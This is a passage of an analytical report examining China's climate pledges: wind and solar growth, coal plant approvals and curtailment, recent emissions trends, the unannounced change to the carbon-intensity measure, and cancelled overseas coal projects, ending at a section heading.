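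Investment in factories made each new solar farm cheaper. By late 2025 China's factories could make about 1,200 GW of solar panels a year, while the world installed about 650 GW. Manufacturers competed so hard that many lost money. In 2015 a gigawatt of solar capacity cost around $3 billion to build, according to IEA figures in TaiyangNews' *IEA Projects $1Bn/Day Global Solar Investment In 2026*. Dividing Carbon Brief's figure for solar farm investment in 2025 by the capacity added gives about $0.5 billion per gigawatt in China. Coal power now typically costs 1.5 to 3 times as much as power from solar or onshore wind, according to Climate Action Tracker.

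Provinces and state-owned companies also set their own targets for 2021–25, which called for far more wind and solar than Beijing had asked for. Carbon Brief credits them with a key role in creating the huge "bases" of wind and solar farms. Clean energy construction also supported economic growth, with clean energy accounting for more than 90% of the rise in China's investment in 2025. Carbon Brief estimates that without clean energy the economy would have grown by 3.5% instead of the reported 5.0%.

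Beijing also wants to import less fuel, especially oil and gas. Solar farms do little to reduce these imports on their own, because they mostly replace coal, most of which China mines itself. They help more when they power cars that would otherwise run on imported oil. Clean energy and efficiency saved China, the European Union and three other importing regions about $260 billion in fossil fuel imports in 2025, according to the IEA estimate in Down To Earth's *Clean energy investment saved fuel importers 260 billion in 2025*. China saved the most, mainly by switching to electricity. After the conflict in the Middle East disrupted oil shipments in 2026, the National Energy Administration said wind and solar were helping the country through the energy crisis, as China Daily's *New energy to power green transition* (2026) reported.

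### Whether the pledge caused the build-out

Much of this policy is older than Xi's 2020 pledges. The Renewable Energy Law took effect in 2006, and the feed-in tariffs followed within five years. The government began subsidising electric cars in 2009. In 2015 it included them in Made in China 2025, a plan to lead the world in advanced manufacturing. It later required carmakers to make a minimum share of their cars electric.

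Other measures came after the pledges. In October 2021 Xi announced the first desert wind and solar bases, with about 100 GW of capacity. The next month, to support the new climate goals, the central bank began offering banks cheap funds, at 1.75% interest, to cover 60% of their loans for clean energy and other projects that cut carbon. In 2022 provinces and state-owned companies raised their own targets.

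The 1,200 GW target required China to build only slightly faster than it had in 2016–19. China had about 530 GW of wind and solar at the end of 2020, so it needed to add 67 GW a year to reach the target by 2030. It had added about 60 GW a year in 2016–19 and 120 GW in 2020, when developers were rushing to finish wind farms before a subsidy expired. If China had kept adding 60 GW a year, it would have had about 1,130 GW in 2030, 6% short of the pledge.

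China added wind and solar faster than forecasters expected. In October 2019 the IEA predicted that the whole world would add about 1,200 GW of renewable capacity between 2019 and 2024. China alone added about 1,000 GW of wind and solar in that time. Something therefore changed after 2020, which may or may not have been the pledge.

The timing supports the idea that Xi's 2020 goal of carbon neutrality contributed to the growth. China added about 30 GW of solar in 2019, 87 GW in 2022 and 217 GW in 2023. This is roughly the delay to expect if ministries and provinces had to turn the goal into plans before builders could carry them out. The central bank's scheme is direct evidence that the goal led to cheaper loans for clean energy. The goal may also have encouraged companies to build factories by convincing them that demand would last for decades. Those factories then made panels cheap for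 everyone.

But panel prices also fell steeply in 2023, which would have encouraged construction even without a pledge. China had also beaten its earlier targets. In 2015 it promised to have 300 GW of wind and solar by 2020, and it reached about 530 GW. China also passed its electric car targets years early, though Xi's headline international promises did not mention electric cars until 2025. The comparison isn't perfect, because electric cars were part of the domestic plan for carbon peaking. Still, their growth shows that industrial policy and falling costs can lead China to far exceed its targets without a headline international promise.

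Developers hurried to finish solar projects before the price guarantee ended. *Why China's solar boom is slowing down* (Patel, 2026) reported that they added 93 GW in May 2025 but only 14 GW in June. In the first nine months of 2026 they added about 110 GW, 54% less than a year earlier. Beijing did not weaken its climate pledges during this period, and Xi added the 2035 targets in September 2025.

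The fall exaggerates the effect, because developers finished many projects early that they would otherwise have built in 2026, to get the old price. Tao Ye called this rush the immediate trigger but thought the main problem was that developers now expected lower returns. The pace in 2026 was also well below that of 2024, when China added 277 GW without a rush to beat the June deadline. David Fishman, an energy consultant, wrote in a LinkedIn post that Patel quoted that developers and banks were still working out how to finance projects without guaranteed income.

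Wind grew while solar slowed, and together they added about 170 GW in the first nine months of 2026, close to the government's goal of 200 GW for the year. The IEA cut its forecast for growth in China's renewable capacity by 13% because of the new pricing system (Kizhakedath, 2026, *China Renewable Energy Market Forecast Cut by 13 Percent*). It still expects China to beat its new 2030 target of at least 2,800 GW of wind and solar by almost 30%.

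Prices, costs and loans affected the speed of construction much more than Xi's promise of 1,200 GW did. That number was close to the existing trend, and builders kept going long after they had passed it. The broader goal of carbon neutrality probably added something, since the central bank and the provinces acted on it. It is harder to say how much, because cheap panels and the wish for economic growth and lower oil imports encouraged construction at the same time.

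## Coal plants and the promise to peak emissions

While China was exceeding its wind and solar targets, it was opening coal plants at the fastest rate in a decade. In April 2021 Xi had promised to "strictly control" coal power projects, to limit the growth of coal consumption in 2021–25 and to phase it down in 2026–30. China has kept these promises to limit coal much less well than its promises to build.

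### What China built after the 2021 promise

CREA and Global Energy Monitor (GEM), a research group that maps the world's coal plants, track each project from permit to the start of construction and to commissioning, when the plant begins operating. Most of the table's figures for 2022 and 2023 come from CREA and GEM (2024), and those for 2024 from CREA's *When coal won’t step aside*. Later figures come from *Built to peak* (Qin, Shearer and Schaepe, 2026) and *Built for backup, contracted to run* (Qin and Shearer, 2026). All figures are in gigawatts.

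| Period | Permitted | Construction started | Commissioned | Retired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 23 | up to 33 | about 30 | – |
| 2022 | 104 | 54 | 28 | – |
| 2023 | 114 | 70 | 50 | – |
| 2024 | 67 | 95 | 31 | 15 in 2021–24 combined |
| 2025 | 45 | 83 | 78 | 1 by June |
| First half of 2026 | 8.6 | 25.4 | 30 | 2.7 |

Coal plant approvals more than quadrupled in the year after Xi spoke, and in 2022 and 2023 provinces approved about two plants a week. Approvals over those two years were four times as high as in 2016–20, according to Champenois and Myllyvirta's *China risks missing multiple climate commitments as coal power approvals continue*. Global Energy Monitor judged the construction inconsistent with Xi's promise, according to Carbon Brief's *China responsible for 95% of new coal power construction in 2023*.

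Coal plants take a few years to build, so the approvals of 2022–23 led to a record amount of new capacity in 2025. That year China commissioned about as much coal power as India added, net of closures, between 2015 and 2024.

Approvals have since dropped. China permitted 8.6 GW in the first half of 2026, 63% less than a year earlier, and Qin and Shearer think tighter central scrutiny has begun to have an effect. In April 2026 Beijing told officials to "reasonably control" both the capacity and the output of coal power. But another 274 GW, equal to 22% of the existing fleet, already has permits or is under construction. Developers also proposed or revived 161 GW of projects in 2025, the most on record, and about 90 GW more in the following six months. Many of these may go ahead, since Christine Shearer of GEM said that about two-thirds of the coal power proposed in China since 2014 is either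 running or still in the pipeline (Patel 2026, *‘Rush’ for new coal in China hits record high in 2025*). Outside China, about two-thirds of proposed coal power never reaches construction.

Old plants have closed slowly. The National Energy Administration aimed to retire 30 GW in 2021–25, but only 16 GW had closed by June 2025, according to figures reported by S&P Global (2025). The total came close to 30 GW by the end of the year, though Qin and colleagues point out that owners kept a significant share of those units as emergency reserves under an arrangement called "retire but not dismantle".

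Xi's promise on coal consumption is harder to judge. China burned 4.76 billion tonnes in 2025, according to a Chinese planning institute cited in China Daily's *Coal use reaching peak plateau amid green goals* (2026). Consumption rose over the five years, but growth had slowed to 0.1% by the final year. Xi never put a number on "strictly limit", so officials can reasonably say they kept this part.

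The promise for 2026–30 has become weaker. Xi spoke of phasing coal consumption down, but *China's CO2 emissions fall in Q2 2026 due to plummeting oil use* (Myllyvirta, 2026) points out that officials only expect it to "enter a plateau" in the new five-year plans. The coal industry's plan, published in August 2026, calls coal a "foundational" source of energy. *What does China's 15th five-year plan for coal mean for climate action?* (Patel, 2026) reports that the plan aims for coal use to peak at some point in the five years, although government-affiliated organisations had earlier suggested a peak before 2027. A plateau would keep Xi's promise if he meant to phase down only the growth in coal use. If he meant coal use itself, as Myllyvirta and Qin and Shearer read him, Beijing has already replaced the promise with an easier one.

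### Why provinces approved so many plants

The power cuts of 2021 and further shortages in 2022 frightened officials into approving more coal plants, which they assumed would prevent the next shortage. Many of the projects permitted in 2022 were not in the plans that provinces had published earlier that year. Qin and colleagues argue that China had enough plants and that the shortages came mainly from an inflexible power system. The events of 2021 partly support this argument, because coal ran short that autumn and extra plants don't help when existing ones can't get fuel.

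Provincial governments approve coal plants, within national plans. A new plant brings a province investment, jobs and a local supply of power, while the province bears only a small part of the climate damage. In the MERICS commentary *China’s new Five-Year Plan upgrades climate objectives*, Krebs (2026) attributes the coal boom to mining companies, power generators and local authorities in coal-rich areas. She adds that Beijing gained too, since the permits supported short-term growth and delayed job losses in mining regions.

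Wealthy coastal provinces also built coal plants. Between 2022 and mid-2026, about 60 GW opened in four large eastern markets that import power, compared with about 57 GW in five northern and western provinces and regions that export it. An eastern province with more coal plants of its own needs less wind and solar power from the west.

Qin and Shearer caution against treating all this as one national decision to rely on coal. Provinces did sign the permits, but they were not defying Beijing, which according to Myllyvirta was actively promoting new coal power in those years.

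Mining companies had their own reason to invest. CREA found that more than 75% of the capacity approved in 2024 had backing from coal miners or from energy groups that own mines. A company that owns both a mine and a power plant has a guaranteed buyer for its coal, so it can profit from a plant that would be a poor investment for anyone else.

Since 2024 coal plants have also received capacity payments, which reward owners for keeping a plant available whether or not it runs. From 2026 provinces must let eligible plants recover at least half of a standard fixed cost through these payments. Half comes to 165 yuan a year per kilowatt. At that rate, the 30 GW that opened in the first half of 2026 would earn almost 5 billion yuan a year if all of it qualified.

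These payments can't have caused the surge of 2022–23, because they started afterwards. They made up only about 5% of coal plants' income in 2024, and under the 2026 rules that share should rise to about 8%. But they give developers a reason to keep proposing large plants, because the money depends on a plant's size and hardly at all on how well it supports the grid. In Henan, which has many coal plants, consumers pay 0.036 yuan per kilowatt hour for capacity. In Qinghai they pay about 0.005 yuan, though Qinghai's few coal units do more to balance wind and solar.

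Developers may also have been rushing to secure projects before climate rules tightened in the new five-year period, which is how Qin and colleagues interpret the record proposals of 2025.

### How coal contracts waste wind and solar power

Curtailment is wind and solar power that farms could have produced but the grid did not take. Qin and Shearer estimate that curtailment in China reached 360 terawatt hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt hours) in the first half of 2026, 49% more than a year earlier. That was about 26% of the potential output of the country's wind and solar farms.

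One cause is how coal plants sell their power. In 2023–25 the government required coal generators to sign annual contracts for at least 80% of the previous year's output, and to bring the total to 90% with shorter contracts. For 2026 it lowered the annual minimum to 70% and let provinces go down to 60%. Even so, the minimum equals about half of all the electricity traded on China's power markets in 2025.

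Suppose a province needs 100 units of power at noon on a sunny, windy day, and its wind and solar farms could supply 80. Its coal plants have contracts to deliver 45 at a price fixed months earlier, and they may owe penalties if they deliver less, so they keep running. That leaves room for only 55 units from wind and solar, and the other 25 go to waste. If the coal plants had cut their output to 20, the province could have used all 80.

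Coal plants can't always do this. A running unit can't go below a certain minimum output, and shutting it down and restarting it burns extra fuel and wears out the equipment. Some contracts are settled only in money, so a plant could cut its output and profit by buying cheap solar power to cover what it owes, but Qin and Shearer argue that even these contracts protect coal plants from low prices that should push them to run less. Grid operators fix the flows on long-distance power lines months ahead, which makes it harder to send surplus power to another province.

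In the year to June 2026, curtailment was about 15–30% in Inner Mongolia, Xinjiang, Qinghai, Gansu and Ningxia, and below 3% in Guangdong, Zhejiang, Jiangsu and Anhui. In the first five regions, power generation from coal and other fuels still rose 2.7% in June.

The official figures are much lower. Grid companies reported using 94% of wind power and 95% of solar power in 2025, which would mean that only 5–6% was wasted. The higher estimate comes from a model that uses weather data to predict what the farms could have produced. The model relies on records from 2020–23 and could be wrong about newer farms, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Myllyvirta thinks the official data greatly understate the problem. He also noted that the government had stopped publishing monthly figures, perhaps because it is revising them.

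Beijing has responded partly by allowing more wind and solar power to go to waste. It used to limit this waste, known as curtailment, to 5%. In 2024 it raised the limit to 10% for provinces with good wind and sun, and the power plan of August 2026 allows 15% in some provinces.

### Emissions since March 2024

Coal approvals and emissions have followed different trends. China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement have been roughly flat since March 2024, according to quarterly estimates by Lauri Myllyvirta of CREA. The table shows year-on-year changes in these emissions.

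| Period | Change in emissions | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | up 0.8% | a rebound after the pandemic early in the year |
| 2025 | down 0.3% | less cement; clean power met most of the growth in electricity demand |
| Jan–Mar 2026 | up 2% | more wind and solar power went to waste |
| Apr–June 2026 | down 1% | oil use fell by 9% |
| July–Sept 2026 | down 3.1% | both coal and oil use fell |

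The figure for 2024 is from Howe (2025), a Reuters report on Myllyvirta's work. The power sector's emissions rose by 4% in the first quarter of 2026, but they would have stayed flat if curtailment had not increased, according to Myllyvirta's *China's CO2 climbs 2% in early 2026* (2026).

After the disruption to shipping through Hormuz, China's oil use for transport fell by 16% in the second quarter. Emissions fell even though coal use rose, the first time that oil had caused a decline. Passenger trips between regions were about level with a year earlier and freight increased by 2.4%, but people used electric vehicles more. The power drawn for charging rose by 60%, while the number of these vehicles on the road rose by 33%.

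Electric vehicles accounted for about a third of the year-on-year fall in oil use in the first half of 2026. The rest came from slower growth in chemical production and from drivers and businesses adapting to high prices. Those changes could reverse when fuel becomes cheaper.

The third quarter is better evidence of a lasting decline, because coal use fell by 3% as well. Emissions had their largest quarterly drop since the Covid lockdowns of 2022, according to *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* (Myllyvirta, 2026). Wind, solar and nuclear plants produced 110 TWh more than a year earlier, over twice the growth in electricity demand, and less wind and solar power was wasted. Coal-fired generation fell by 3.3%. Steel and cement production also fell as construction shrank. Over the first nine months of 2026, emissions were down by 0.5%.

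### Broken promise or backup capacity

China's coal plants have been running less as their number has grown. Capacity rose by 6% in 2025 while output fell by 1.2%, according to Carbon Brief's *New coal plants hit 10 year global high in 2025*. Output rose by 3.4% in the first half of 2026, but capacity grew faster, and the average plant ran for about 46% of the time. Coal supplied 49.7% of China's electricity in those months, the first time its share was below half in the first half of any year.

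The new plants may be meant as backup. Krebs writes that officials justified most of the projects as security for a grid with more wind and solar power, and she thinks Beijing would accept that many of the plants never recover their cost. On this view, the plants do little harm to the climate if they mostly stand idle.

The companies that built them seem to have planned to run them steadily, not as backup. Newly approved plants, apart from those that also supply heat, were expected to run for more than 4,800 hours a year. The average was 4,685 hours in 2023, when coal plants produced the most power in the past decade. Of the units that opened in 2025, 52 had a capacity of at least 1 GW, a size that works best at steady, high output. A backup plant also doesn't need a contract for 60–70% of the previous year's sales. CREA found that local governments justified many of the 2024 approvals on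 the grounds of economic development. By early 2025, developers described more than 60% of newly permitted projects as "regulation" or "support" for the power system, but they give up nothing by using those labels.

China also had backup from energy storage. It added about 74 GW in 2025, mostly batteries, close to the 78 GW of coal power it commissioned that year.

Xi promised to "strictly control" coal power projects, but provinces permitted about 350 GW of them in 2021–25. A fourfold increase in approvals is not strict control in any ordinary sense, so China broke the promise as worded, although officials can deny it because the promise set no numerical limit. The broken promise has so far done less harm than the construction figures suggest, because the plants run for relatively few hours. It has still done some harm, because coal plants with guaranteed sales have displaced available wind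 and solar power.

The next few years will show whether the plants become backup in practice. If coal output stays at its 2025 level, all 274 GW opens and few existing plants close, the average plant will run about 42% of the time by 2030. Owners would lose income, and they may press the government to protect their sales. If officials end the minimum contracts and let running hours fall, the view that the plants are backup will be much more plausible.

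### Whether emissions have peaked

Xi's promise requires China's carbon dioxide emissions to peak by 2029. Myllyvirta estimates that they have been highest so far in 2024. If emissions fall by 0.5% in 2026, they will be about 0.8% below the 2024 level, and a single year of 1% growth would set a new record.

The data are too imprecise to settle such a small difference, partly because coal consumption is hard to measure. Myllyvirta said of the 2025 figure that "we can't say with certainty yet that it's a fall" (TerraDaily, 2026). The government has also changed how it measures emissions, which could affect the date of the peak.

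Emissions also fell during the lockdowns of 2022 and then rebounded. A drop during an oil crisis and a construction slump could end the same way. The evidence for a peak would be much more convincing if emissions stayed below the 2024 level for several years, including at least one with normal fuel prices and solid economic growth. Another sign would be clean power growing faster than total energy demand year after year, since fossil fuel use would then have to fall.

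That second condition may hold in 2026. Myllyvirta expects clean power to grow by more than total energy demand this year, although developers are adding solar capacity more slowly. He thinks the outlook depends on that balance and on how the government responds to slower economic growth. Large spending on construction, for instance, would raise demand for steel and cement. Crude oil imports have also rebounded as China refills its stockpiles, according to a Bloomberg report in Carbon Brief's *China Briefing 26 November 2026*, though stored oil adds no emissions until someone burns it.

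Power generation accounts for about 63% of the coal China burns, steel for 15% and building materials for 6%. *Coal plateaus in China amid electrification surge* (Perozo, 2026) reports that coal-fired generation had stopped growing in 17 of 26 provinces and regions by September 2026. Chemical plants, which turn coal into products usually made from oil, are the main exception. Their coal use grew by more than 10% in 2025, though growth has since slowed.

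China can keep Xi's promise even if 2024 turns out not to be the peak, since emissions could rise to a higher level by 2029 and then fall. A peak in 2024 would be better for the climate and would make the 2035 target stricter.

If emissions have peaked, China would have kept its promise mainly by building wind and solar power and electric cars, which displaced fossil fuels. The property slump also helped by reducing demand for steel and cement. Limits on coal had little to do with it, and provinces were approving more coal plants at the same time.

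### What forecasts show for 2035 and 2060

In its *World Energy Outlook 2026*, the IEA expects China's carbon dioxide emissions from energy to peak before 2030 under the policies the government has announced. It expects them to then fall by 1.9 billion tonnes by 2035, the largest fall of any region, as Carbon Brief reported. Myllyvirta's figures imply that China emits roughly 11 billion tonnes a year from fossil fuels and cement, so the fall would be about 17%.

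China's target is a cut of 7–10% in all greenhouse gases. CREA's figures imply that gases other than carbon dioxide add about 3 billion tonnes a year, so the target amounts to a cut of 1.0–1.4 billion tonnes if forests absorb as much as they do now. The forecast cut in carbon dioxide alone would meet the target unless other gases rose by at least half a billion tonnes. The 2035 emissions target therefore looks cautious, like the one for wind and solar capacity. But the forecast assumes that officials will carry out announced policies, and the coal promise of 2021 was also an announced policy.

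China's pledge to reach carbon neutrality before 2060 is much harder to assess. If China only just meets its 2035 target, it will have about 25 years to eliminate or offset the remaining 90–93% of its peak emissions. That means cutting about 3.7% of the peak level every year, roughly twice the pace the 2035 target would require if emissions peaked as late as 2030. Replacing coal power is also one of the easier steps, because wind and solar are already cheaper, while steel, cement and chemical plants will be harder to change.

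The new coal plants will make the task more expensive. A plant that opened in 2025 will be 35 years old in 2060. Almost 100 GW of China's coal power will turn 30 during 2026–30, and officials have so far preferred to extend the lives of old units. Owners could close the newer plants early or keep them as a rarely used reserve, but Shearer told Patel that building them "locks capital into fossil fuels" and weakens the incentive to build cleaner alternatives.

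## The missed carbon-intensity target and the changed measure

Unlike Xi's promises on coal, the five-year plan for 2021–25 set a binding numerical target, an 18% cut in carbon intensity. When the government announced the target in 2021, analysts told Carbon Brief they expected a cut of 20% or more.

China fell far behind its target because growth during and after the pandemic relied heavily on energy-intensive industry. Myllyvirta (2026), in *China’s new carbon metric leaves Germany-sized gap in its emissions*, added up the yearly progress and found that carbon intensity fell 12.4% over the five years. About 4.7% of that came in 2025 alone, according to an analysis quoted by Human Progress, so the first four years brought only about 8%. An even pace would have brought almost 15% by then.

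In September 2025 the environment minister, Huang Runqiu, acknowledged that the targets had become "more challenging". He blamed the pandemic, extreme weather and trade tensions, but said China was still "broadly" on track for its 2030 pledge. In March 2026 the new five-year plan reported that carbon intensity had fallen by 17.7%. The environment ministry's annual climate report repeated that figure in October.

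The government had changed what it counted without announcing the change. By the measure in use when officials accepted the target, China missed it by almost a third. On the same measure, Dialogue Earth's *China’s new carbon target tests balance between GDP growth and climate action* puts the fall in carbon intensity at 13%, and three specialists at the Institute for Global Decarbonization Progress (iGDP), a Chinese think tank, put it at 13–15%. These estimates are all well below the 18% target, and even the figure on the new measure is slightly short.

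### What each measure counts

Until 2026, outsiders could closely reproduce the official figures by multiplying China's reported use of coal, oil and gas by official emission factors and dividing the result by GDP. This counted both fuel that was burned and fuel used as raw material, such as coal turned into plastic. It left out carbon dioxide from other industrial processes. The largest of these is cement-making, in which the heated limestone itself gives off carbon dioxide.

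The first sign of a change was a footnote in the National Bureau of Statistics of China's *Statistical Communiqué of the People's Republic of China* (2026), published on 28 February. It described carbon intensity as covering emissions from "energy activities and industrial production". Myllyvirta takes this to mean that the measure now includes industrial processes and excludes fossil fuels used as raw material. Carbon that escapes from a chemical plant would still count as a process emission, but carbon that ends up in the plastic would not. The bureau's figure for 2025, a 5% fall reported by CGTN (2026), already used the new measure.

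Suppose a country's emissions from burning fuel stay at 90 units of carbon over some period. The carbon in its chemical plants' raw material rises from 5 units to 15, and the carbon released by its cement kilns falls from 15 to 10. Emissions rise from 95 to 105 on the old measure, which counts the fuel and the raw material, but fall from 105 to 100 on the new one, which counts the fuel and the kilns.

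The change is reasonable in principle, because the new measure would be more accurate if all the carbon in the raw material stayed in plastic. It also happened to help China in two ways. Cement output fell by 30% between 2020 and 2025 as construction slumped, and raw-material use grew from 7% to 13% of all fossil fuel consumption.

China has officially explained the new method only once, in reply to a question from Canada in April 2026. In the UNFCCC's *A compilation of questions to – and answers by – China* (2026), China called the change an "expansion of sectoral coverage" and listed fuel burning and the carbon dioxide from raw materials for ammonia, methanol, lead and a few other products. But China had already given the same list as its old definition in its first transparency report, a progress report filed with the UNFCCC in December 2024. Cement isn't on the list. The answer therefore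 can't explain how 12.4% became 17.7%. Carbon Brief also asked the statistics bureau and the environment ministry for comment, but its article, last amended in July, includes no reply from either.

### The missing 730 million tonnes

Emissions equal GDP multiplied by carbon intensity. China's GDP grew by 5.4% a year in 2020–25, or 30% in total. Emissions therefore rose by 14% if carbon intensity fell by 12.4% (1.30 × 0.876 = 1.14), but by 7% if it fell by 17.7% (1.30 × 0.823 = 1.07). Myllyvirta calculates that the difference is about 730 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, roughly what Germany emits.

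He then estimated how much of this the change of scope could explain. The table gives his figures, which don't add up exactly because they are rounded.

| Change in China's yearly emissions, 2020–25 | Million tonnes |
|---|---|
| Rise on the old measure | +1,430 |
| Less carbon dioxide from making cement | −300 |
| More carbon stored in plastics, rubber and other products | −100 |
| More plastic burned as waste, and more process emissions from metals | +60 |
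| Rise that the new scope should show | about +1,070 |
| Rise that the official 17.7% implies | +690 |
| Unexplained | about 380 |

The new scope therefore explains about half of the gap. Extra carbon stored in products could explain the rest only if it came to about 500 million tonnes, but the output of the main chemical products suggests about 110 million.

Much of the raw material never becomes a lasting product. When a plant makes olefins (the building blocks of plastics) from coal, only about 30% of the carbon ends up in the product. Ammonia, whose output grew by 52%, contains no carbon. Cities also burn more of their waste, which releases the carbon in discarded plastic. Road builders used less bitumen, which stores carbon in asphalt.

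Myllyvirta thinks that either the new measure leaves out some emissions or officials are failing to record them. He finds some support for the second explanation in China's inventories, the detailed emissions accounts it sends to the UN. Between 2018 and 2021, the use of fossil fuels as raw material grew by 29%, but recorded process emissions from the chemical industry grew by only 13%. Time pressure may contribute, because the bureau has to publish carbon intensity within weeks of the end of the year.

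Detailed energy statistics were available only up to 2023, so his estimate uses totals for 2024 and 2025 from the bureau's yearly reports, and commercial data for coal in the chemical industry. It also assumes that output of solvents, lubricants and bitumen did not change after 2023, and that plastic's share of burned waste stayed constant. Ryna Cui, a researcher at the University of Maryland who did not work on the analysis, agreed that the new method is unclear but said that "limited data" made its effect hard to verify fully.

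The size of the unexplained part also depends on how far carbon intensity fell on the old measure. If it fell by 15%, the top of iGDP's range, emissions on that measure rose by only 10.5%, and most of the 380 million tonnes would disappear. Official fuel data make that unlikely. According to the National Bureau of Statistics of China (2026), total energy use rose by 24.2% in the five years, and coal's share fell from 56.7% to 51.4%. Coal use, measured by energy content, therefore rose by about 13%. By the same calculation, oil use rose by 20% and gas use by 29%. Unless the fuels became cleaner, combined emissions from the three must have risen by at least 13%, so carbon intensity can't have fallen by much more than 13%.

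### The earlier change to energy intensity

The government had already redefined energy intensity in 2023 or 2024 (Carbon Brief's articles give both dates) to exclude non-fossil energy and fossil fuels used as raw material. Based on the yearly figures, energy intensity fell by 12.2% in 2021–25, according to Dialogue Earth, short of the 13.5% target. If the government had kept counting all energy, the fall would have been about 4.5%, because energy use rose by 24.2% while GDP rose by 30%.

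Part of this change was justified, because the old energy quotas had penalised provinces for using solar power. The reason for leaving out raw materials is weaker. Myllyvirta argues that leaving them out was a major incentive for the chemical industry to expand, and that industry was responsible for more than half of the growth in China's fossil fuel use over the five years.

### What the new measure does to the 2030 targets

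The change matters most for Xi's pledge to cut carbon intensity by more than 65% between 2005 and 2030. By 2020 the official cut was 48.4%. Myllyvirta's article mistakenly gives roughly this figure, 48%, as Wen's 2009 pledge. The table shows intensity from 2020 onward on each measure, with the 2005 level set at 100.

| | Old measure | New measure |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in 2020–25 | 12.4% | 17.7% |
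| Level in 2025 | 45.2 | 42.5 |
| Further cut needed to reach 35 by 2030 | 23% | 18% |
| Level in 2030 if China cuts 17% | 37.5 | 35.2 |
| Emissions in 2030, compared with 2025, if China just meets the pledge and GDP grows by 4.5–5% a year | 1–4% lower | 3–5% higher |

The new column is approximate because it combines a new-measure figure for 2020–25 with an old-measure figure for 2005–20. The plan's 17% target for 2026–30 still looks convenient, because a 17% cut would bring China within a fraction of a point of its pledge on the new measure but leave it about 2.5 points short on the old one.

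Climate Action Tracker pointed out in its *REACTION* to the plan that the 17% target lets emissions rise by about 3% even if GDP grows by only 4.5% a year. Li Shuo of the Asia Society Policy Institute called the target a "quiet recalibration" that showed how difficult the 2030 goal had become.

The iGDP specialists dispute that the pledge has become easier. In Dialogue Earth's *China's new carbon-intensity measure has not changed its climate pledges*, they argue that China uses two systems: a quick yearly indicator for judging provinces under the five-year plans, and the national inventory for measuring progress on the UN pledge. They say changing the first can't alter the second. *Facilitative Multilateral Consideration of Progress* (Chen, 2026), presented to the UN in June 2026, supports them because it still measured the 65% pledge by "energy related" emissions. If China keeps to that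 definition until 2030, it will need roughly the 23% cut, but its own plan aims for only 17%.

They also argue that the change does not affect the promise to peak emissions, because the inventory covers all emissions from fuel burning and industry. That would be right if the unexplained 380 million tonnes came only from a difference in which emissions the measure covers. But if officials are failing to record emissions from chemical plants, the inventory could miss them too, and China could report a peak while actual emissions were still rising. The unexplained amount is about 3% of national emissions, several times the apparent fall in emissions since 2024.

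### The case for the new measure

The iGDP specialists defend the new measure mainly on the grounds that it covers more emissions. A province can cut emissions from electricity by building wind farms, but cutting them from cement and steel plants takes different materials, lower output or carbon-capture equipment. Local officials now have a binding reason to cut these emissions. If construction recovers, the extra cement will count against them, which it would not have done before. The specialists acknowledge that the timing made the 2021–25 result look better, but they call it logical to add an industry while it is shrinking, because later targets then start from the lower level.

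This is a good argument for using the new measure from 2026, but not for applying it to a target set in 2021, since officials could have reported both figures for 2021–25 and switched afterwards. Huang's explanation that the pandemic and trade tensions made the target harder to meet accounts for the miss but not for the change in measure. Myllyvirta himself accepts that the UN climate framework leaves China free to define its own pledge.

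Teng Fei, an energy researcher at Tsinghua University, told Dialogue Earth that the 17% target may turn out to be harder to meet than the 18% target was. The property slump that helped China in 2021–25 may not continue. More than 10% of the growth in electricity demand also came from sources that planners had not expected, including data centres and factories making solar cells, batteries and electric cars. China has no cap on total emissions, and Teng said a strict one would be hard to set because a difference of one percentage point in yearly growth changes emissions by 600–700 million tonnes over five years.

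In 2026, by contrast, China is so far on course to beat the government's target of a 3.8% fall in carbon intensity. Emissions were 0.5% lower after nine months. If they end the year down by the same amount and GDP grows by 4.5%, intensity will fall by almost 5%. Climate Action Tracker expects China to meet the 17% target without any new policy.

Larsen, writing for the London School of Economics, defends the softer targets because they let China burn more coal for a while if an oil or gas shock forces it to. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz was such a shock. This may explain why Beijing chose 17%, but it could have set a looser target without changing how it measures the last five years.

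Cui said the coverage of China's goals was improving, but that setting a target by one definition and tracking it by another left "room for manipulation".

### How outsiders noticed

Outsiders could detect the change because China still publishes its fuel use, GDP and output of cement and plastics. The iGDP specialists warn that estimating emissions from intensity figures is risky because officials revise GDP and don't publish process emissions regularly. But their own institute used the same method in *Behind the Data* (2024) to estimate China's emissions for 2013–21. The specialists agree with Myllyvirta that China should publish more detailed data more often.

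China's second transparency report to the UN is due by the end of 2026 and had not appeared by early December. Myllyvirta expects it to clarify the new method, but it is unlikely to settle what happened in 2021–25, because China told Japan and the European Union that its emissions inventories run three years behind. On that schedule, this report would cover emissions up to 2023, and the 2028 report would be the first to include 2025. The 2030 inventory, which will be used to judge the 65% pledge, would arrive in 2034, or in 2032 if China catches up to the standard two-year delay.

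## Promises carried out abroad: coal, aid and vaccines

In September 2021 Xi told the UN that China would "not build new coal-fired power projects abroad". Outsiders can check this promise without Chinese statistics, because host governments publish permits and power plans and companies disclose their projects. CREA and People of Asia for Climate Solutions, a campaign group with teams in China and the Philippines, have reviewed these records every year since.

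When Xi spoke, Chinese companies and banks were backing 103 coal plants abroad that were planned, permitted or under construction, with a combined capacity of 102 GW. The table shows the position in July 2025, according to *Four years on* (Nesan, Qiu and Wang, 2025). It covers more than 102 GW, partly because developers have proposed new plants since the pledge.

| Status in July 2025 | Capacity (GW) | Lifetime carbon dioxide (billion tonnes) |
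|---|---|---|
| Cancelled since the pledge | 59.3 | 6.1 (avoided) |
| Planned or permitted | 19.3 | 2.1 |
| Under construction | 12.1 | 1.3 |
| Operating | 30.9 | 3.6 |
| Built but idle | 1.3 | 0.1 |

Over their lifetimes, the cancelled plants would have emitted a little more than half of what China now emits in a year. The pipeline of unfinished plants shrank from 49.5 GW to 31.4 GW in the year to July 2025, mostly because 16.4 GW was cancelled. About 4 GW left the pipeline because the plants opened.

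The next update, in September 2026, showed that cancellations had slowed. The total had reached 61.5 GW, or two-thirds of what was planned in 2021, which The Star's *China has scrapped two-thirds of its planned coal power plants abroad* (2026) also reported. Developers and governments dropped 7.1 GW in the latest year, mostly in Zimbabwe, Bangladesh and Indonesia, according to the Thai business newspaper Krungthep Turakij (2026). Another 3.3 GW went into construction and 20.5 GW was still planned. Despite the 7.1 GW of new cancellations, the total is only 2.2 GW above the 2025 one, so CREA must have revised its earlier count, or some cancelled projects must have come back. One such revival happened in 2024, when Barisal Unit 2 in Bangladesh moved from cancelled to planned.

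### Whether the pledge stopped the plants

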